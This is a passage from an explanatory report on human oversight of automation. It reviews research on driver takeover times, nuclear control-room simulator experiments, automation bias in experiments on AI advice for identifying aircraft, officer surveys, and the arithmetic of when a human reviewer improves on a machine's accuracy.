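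The Pentagon does not seem to be rushing to use AI in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work, although some work continues, such as protecting nuclear networks from hackers. The Arms Control Association's director, by contrast, describes the nuclear powers as rapidly bringing AI into their nuclear operations. Much of the evidence is secret, but Scharre and Depp's account is more specific.

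Changing the launch plans would give a president more time than any software could. Critics of launch under attack have long wanted to take the silo-based missiles off high alert, so that nobody could fire them within minutes of a warning. A real attack might then destroy most of them, and some strategists fear that this would tempt an enemy to launch one. But a president who was prepared to retaliate from submarines could wait half an hour to see whether any warheads arrived.

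## Experiments on taking over from automation and trusting its advice

Researchers can hand control of a car back to a driver who is reading a magazine, or give a student wrong advice about an aircraft, and record what happens, but they cannot run an experiment on how a president would use an extra half hour to decide.

### From the steering wheel to the mirrors

An automated car that reaches roadworks or faded lane markings may prompt its driver to take over. *Takeover time* usually runs from this prompt until the driver steers, brakes or switches the automation off.

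Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reviewed the research in 2017 and found that drivers took about 3 seconds on average to take over from automation. But many of those experiments gave drivers only a few seconds before a simulated hazard, so the drivers hurried. Eriksson and Stanton then asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at 70 miles an hour with no emergency. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had nothing else to do and 6 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest takeover took nearly 26 seconds in the first condition and 21 seconds in the second.

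A designer has to plan for slow drivers. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side, with half of all drivers taking over within 6 seconds and one in twenty needing more than 15. A 10-second warning would then be too short for about 18% of drivers, even though the average takeover time is 7 seconds. A 2019 analysis of 129 studies, led by Bo Zhang, found that the average and spread of takeover times tend to rise together, so anything that slows the typical driver probably delays the slowest ones even more.

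A driver who has taken the wheel is also not necessarily ready to drive. In a German simulator study by Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues, 90% of heavily distracted drivers had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to glance at the side mirror and the speedometer.

Grasping the wheel is a practised movement that requires no knowledge of the traffic, but to change lanes safely a driver must know where the other cars are and how fast they are moving. A driver can judge another car's speed only by watching it for a while. Zhenji Lu and colleagues (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct each scene. Participants placed the cars more accurately as viewing time increased, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their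 speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

### Ten seconds, then a stop

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop.

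Ten seconds would have been enough for most of Vogelpohl's distracted drivers to switch off the automation, but not for all of them to check the mirror and their speed. The regulation makes up for this in part by not leaving a late driver without any control of the car. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres during the 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop, and the driver can still take over during that time. (A car standing in a motorway lane is a poor safe state, but it is better than a moving car with nobody in charge.)

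The regulation also requires the automated car, not the driver, to handle the worst emergencies, such as by braking or swerving when another car suddenly cuts in. Boeing, by contrast, expected the pilots of the 737 MAX to deal with a malfunction within seconds. The regulation does not guarantee the driver the 10 seconds, however, because a car with a severe fault may begin to stop at once.

Driverless taxis eliminate the handover. A passenger in a Waymo car has no duty to drive and may not know how. If the car cannot continue, it pulls over or stops. It can request help from remote staff with a confusing scene, such as a closed lane, but it keeps control of the steering and brakes while waiting for a response.

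This removes the passenger's takeover time, but the car may have to wait in a queue for staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. They could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation first, and they sent so many requests at once that the delays contributed to traffic jams. One operator supervising 20 microreactors could face the same problem after a storm.

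### Approving and vetoing in a simulated control room

A handover in a nuclear control room can be as small as one step of a procedure. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes two simulator experiments for the US nuclear regulator. In one, 45 university students worked through an emergency procedure for a plant that had lost all its AC power, while researchers played the other two crew members.

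Each student did the procedure twice. In one run, the computer waited for the student to approve or overrule each step, an arrangement called having a person in the loop. In the other, with the person on the loop, it went ahead unless the student overruled it within a set time. The students responded faster on the loop, averaging 7.3 seconds instead of 8.8. But they felt more hurried, rating the time pressure at 28 out of 100 instead of 19, and some brain and heart measurements suggested a higher workload. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time left to object was itself a burden.

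The experiment measured how fast the students responded but not how often they were right. The computer gave a wrong result on two of the 25 steps in each run, so it would have been useful to know whether the faster students missed more of these mistakes.

The second experiment did measure accuracy. Its 31 students had to approve every step, and the computer was wrong on six steps out of 45. The students were right 97% of the time on the repetitive task of approving power changes, and 83% of the time when they had to watch one gauge for five minutes. They were also supposed to watch twelve other gauges and tap any that fell below 20%, but they caught only 58% of those.

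Yet the students rated their overall workload at about 17 out of 100. They apparently had attention to spare but still missed four in ten gauge warnings. Designers who automate one job so that an operator can supervise several others should not assume that the operator will use the spare attention to supervise them.

The researchers also varied the difficulty. In the easier run, the computer drew a box around the exact control the student needed, and in the harder run it drew the box around a group of controls. The students found the harder run more mentally demanding, but their accuracy and their trust in the automation did not change significantly.

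Qing, Liu and colleagues found a different drawback of automation in a Chinese experiment (*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, 2021). They had 20 nuclear engineering students handle a simulated leak in a steam generator. Each student used three versions of the emergency procedure in random order: one on paper, one that showed the same pages on a screen with links between them, and one that also displayed the readings and controls for each step. At a random moment, the experimenters froze the screens and asked the student what was happening in the plant and what would happen next.

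| Compared with paper | Pages on a screen | Automatic display of readings |
|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 6.6 points higher | 21.9 points higher |
| Mental workload | Lower | Lowest |
| Noticing the plant's condition | Worse | Worst |
| Predicting what comes next | No clear difference | Worse |

The students with the most automated version did the job best but were the least aware of the plant's state. Qing and colleagues think the students stopped searching the other screens because the procedure showed them the information they needed. The display never left out anything important during the experiment, so the students' lack of awareness did not hurt their performance. It would have at Three Mile Island, where the crew needed to notice readings that did not fit their explanation.

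These two studies' findings on whether automation reduces workload appear to conflict, but the systems they tested worked differently. The Chinese system fetched information and let the student act, whereas the American one gave the student a deadline for objecting. The first quite plausibly makes work easier, while the second makes it more hurried.

### Trust, reliance and being right

Trust experiments measure at least three things, which studies often conflate. *Stated trust* is what people report in a questionnaire. *Observed reliance* is how often they do what the machine recommends. *Correct reliance* means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

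In the first experiment of the American control-room study, the students' trust scores were in the mid-50s on a scale from 12 to 84. Watkins and colleagues conclude that the students trusted the automation too little, because it was about 90% reliable. But nobody knows what score would be right for a 90% reliable system, and the students had just watched it make mistakes, which may have lowered their scores.

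In the second experiment, the researchers defined "automation dependence" as the percentage of steps on which a student followed the computer's recommendation. For checking tasks, however, their formula adds correct approvals and correct rejections, so a student who caught the computer's mistake counted as having depended on it. The 94% dependence they report for these tasks is the students' accuracy.

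For gauge-watching tasks, the formula counts correct answers that students gave through the computerised procedure instead of by hand on the panel. This share rose from 41% in the easier run to 52% in the harder one, which may mean that people rely on automation more when the work gets harder. But each run had only four such tasks, so the difference is less than half a task per student.

Stated beliefs can also differ from decisions, as they did for the British members of parliament in the survey on automated nuclear threats. Most participants in laboratory studies have not seen the track record of the system they are using, unlike the F-16 pilots who came to trust their ground-collision system.

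### Advice about an unknown aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on military AI advice, which tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The survey took place in 2022, before most people had used chatbots.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told participants the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

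People with some background in AI relied on the AI more than those with the least or the most, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those in between, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. On this view, beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognise its limits.

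That explanation is reasonable, but the curve only shows how often people changed their minds, not how often they should have. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, and guessing would produce 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested source, so calling this automation bias seems harsh.

A further analysis comes closer to measuring whether participants relied on AI correctly. It covers those who did badly in practice and then changed an answer on AI advice. About half of the changes were for the better among participants with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

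People changed their answers most often when the adviser was labelled a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was described as still being tested, they preferred the algorithm, perhaps because they expected an unfinished machine to make fewer mistakes than an untrained person.

### Cadets and officers

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also been to university.

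| | Public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18% | 8% |

The two groups reported almost the same trust in AI, but the cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following its advice. (The paper also gives lower figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.) The cadets were also more influenced by how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, and whether that adviser was a person or a machine made little difference.

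Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets may instead have been better at recognising the aircraft. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was much more familiar.

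The paper's other main finding is that both groups often rejected correct advice, the public in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. The true rate of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to a machine's even when the machine is more reliable, may be much lower. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four rounds out of nine, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The table of results includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, including rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected its advice.

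Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the summary of two experiments that give stronger evidence of aversion. In them, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid and tended to trust it too little, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

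Some of this reluctance may have been justified, because a strike that could kill many civilians calls for more certainty than one on an empty truck. The result is consistent with the accounts of 20-second approvals in Gaza, because an officer who is cautious in an experiment may be much less so in a war, with a long list of targets and a commander who has already accepted the software's error rate.

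Surveys of more senior officers measure attitudes rather than decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It was a *conjoint* experiment, which randomly varies several features of an imagined system to find out which ones affect people's opinions. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members' trust in working with AI depends on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they think it is, and how well it is regulated. They were doubtful about teaming up with machines in a war against a near-equal opponent.

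Lushenko (2023) points out in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can still approve weapons they do not trust. They might do so because they expect an opponent to have similar weapons, or because they think approval is up to their superiors. A survey that measures only trust could therefore badly underestimate how much officers will use a system.

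*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* found that students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course, surveyed in 2023 and 2025, strongly supported using AI in demanding military tasks, provided that a human stayed on the loop. This condition is weaker than requiring a person to approve each action, and it doesn't specify how much time that person would have to intervene.

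### What time pressure does

It is unclear from the aircraft experiment whether hurried people rely more on advice. In the harder rounds, participants had 7 seconds instead of 10 and changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often. But the researchers also hid more of the aircraft in those rounds, which always came last. The increase could come from the shorter time, the worse picture or fatigue from five rounds.

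Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey isolated the effect of time in two experiments published in 2022. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage for dangerous items. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid of high or low reliability.

Time pressure made people working without an aid less accurate. It did the same to people who received the aid's advice before looking at the image, but not to those who received it afterward. People who see the machine's answer first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it, rather than comparing it with a view they have already formed. Targeting software such as Maven normally gives its answer first.

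Driving studies provide more direct evidence that people check less when they are short of time. In a 2013 experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with 5 seconds decided faster, but their decisions were generally worse and they looked in the mirrors less.

Hurrying reduces checking, at least in cars, and may also increase reliance on automation. Relying more on a machine can be the right choice when time is short. Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time, and a person is right 90% of the time after 20 seconds of study but only 65% after 5 seconds. When they disagree, the person should usually overrule the machine if there are 20 seconds to decide and follow it if there are only 5. To find out whether time pressure causes automation bias, an experiment has to vary only the time available, record what people look at, and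 count separately how often they follow right and wrong advice.

### Whether people improve on the machine

Rieger and Manzey also found that people and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. This result is common. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published an analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

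The arithmetic explains why. Suppose a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer catches half of its 10 mistakes, which adds 5 correct decisions, but also wrongly overrules a tenth of its 90 correct answers, which removes 9. Together they get 86 right, four fewer than the machine alone. In general, if the machine is right with probability r, the reviewer catches a share c of its mistakes and wrongly overrules a share f of its correct answers, the review improves accuracy only if

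c × (1 − r) > f × r.

If the automation is right 90% of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to correct more errors than they introduce. At 99%, they must be more than 99 times as likely, which is very demanding for someone with 20 seconds and no other source of information.

This condition treats all mistakes as equally bad. If approving a wrong target does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the same reviewer prevents 50 units of harm and causes 9, so the review is worth having. A reviewer can therefore make a system safer while lowering its accuracy, and studies that report only accuracy will not show this.

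Newer AI does not necessarily make it easier to combine human and machine judgment. Andrew Bean and colleagues first published an experiment in 2025 that tested whether language models helped 1,298 people in Britain decide what might be wrong with a patient in a written medical case. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 35%, no better than a group without the models. People left important details out of what they told the models and did not always pick up the right suggestion from the answer.

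That study used models from 2024, and the advice in the West Point experiment came from a script. Current models are far more capable and may be better at asking for missing details. If they are also right more often, a reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to wrongly overrule a correct answer. A more useful experiment would give officers a current targeting system, realistic data and different time limits, and compare their decisions with those of the system alone and of officers working without it.

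### Students, simulators and low stakes

Students are a reasonable choice for studying simple procedures, because earlier work in the American control-room programme found that novices and former operators showed broadly similar patterns of workload on such tasks. That work did not compare the two groups on trust. An operator with twenty years at one plant knows which gauges tend to stick, and students lack that experience to base their trust or distrust on.

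Drivers probably take over faster in simulators than they would on the road. A driver in an experiment expects something to happen within the hour, and in Zhang's analysis, people responded faster once they had already been through one takeover. Someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months has no such preparation. Real danger might make that driver move faster, but it would not help much with judging the speed of a car in the next lane.

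The automation's frequent mistakes also keep participants in these experiments alert. The control-room computer was wrong about once in every ten steps, and the aircraft adviser was right or wrong at random. Operators of a real plant would not accept such equipment. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. People may therefore follow wrong advice more often from a system that fails once a year than they do in the laboratory.

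The low stakes could have affected the results in either direction. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for taking part, and misidentifying an aircraft harmed no one. If lives depended on their decisions, they might check more carefully, or they might experience the kind of stress that led the crew of USS *Vincennes* to misread correct data.

Most of these experiments also tested people one at a time and let them accept or reject the advice freely, whereas soldiers and operators work under orders and written procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the results can be bad even if no staff member is biased. Testing for that would require a whole headquarters, including the commander who sets the pace.
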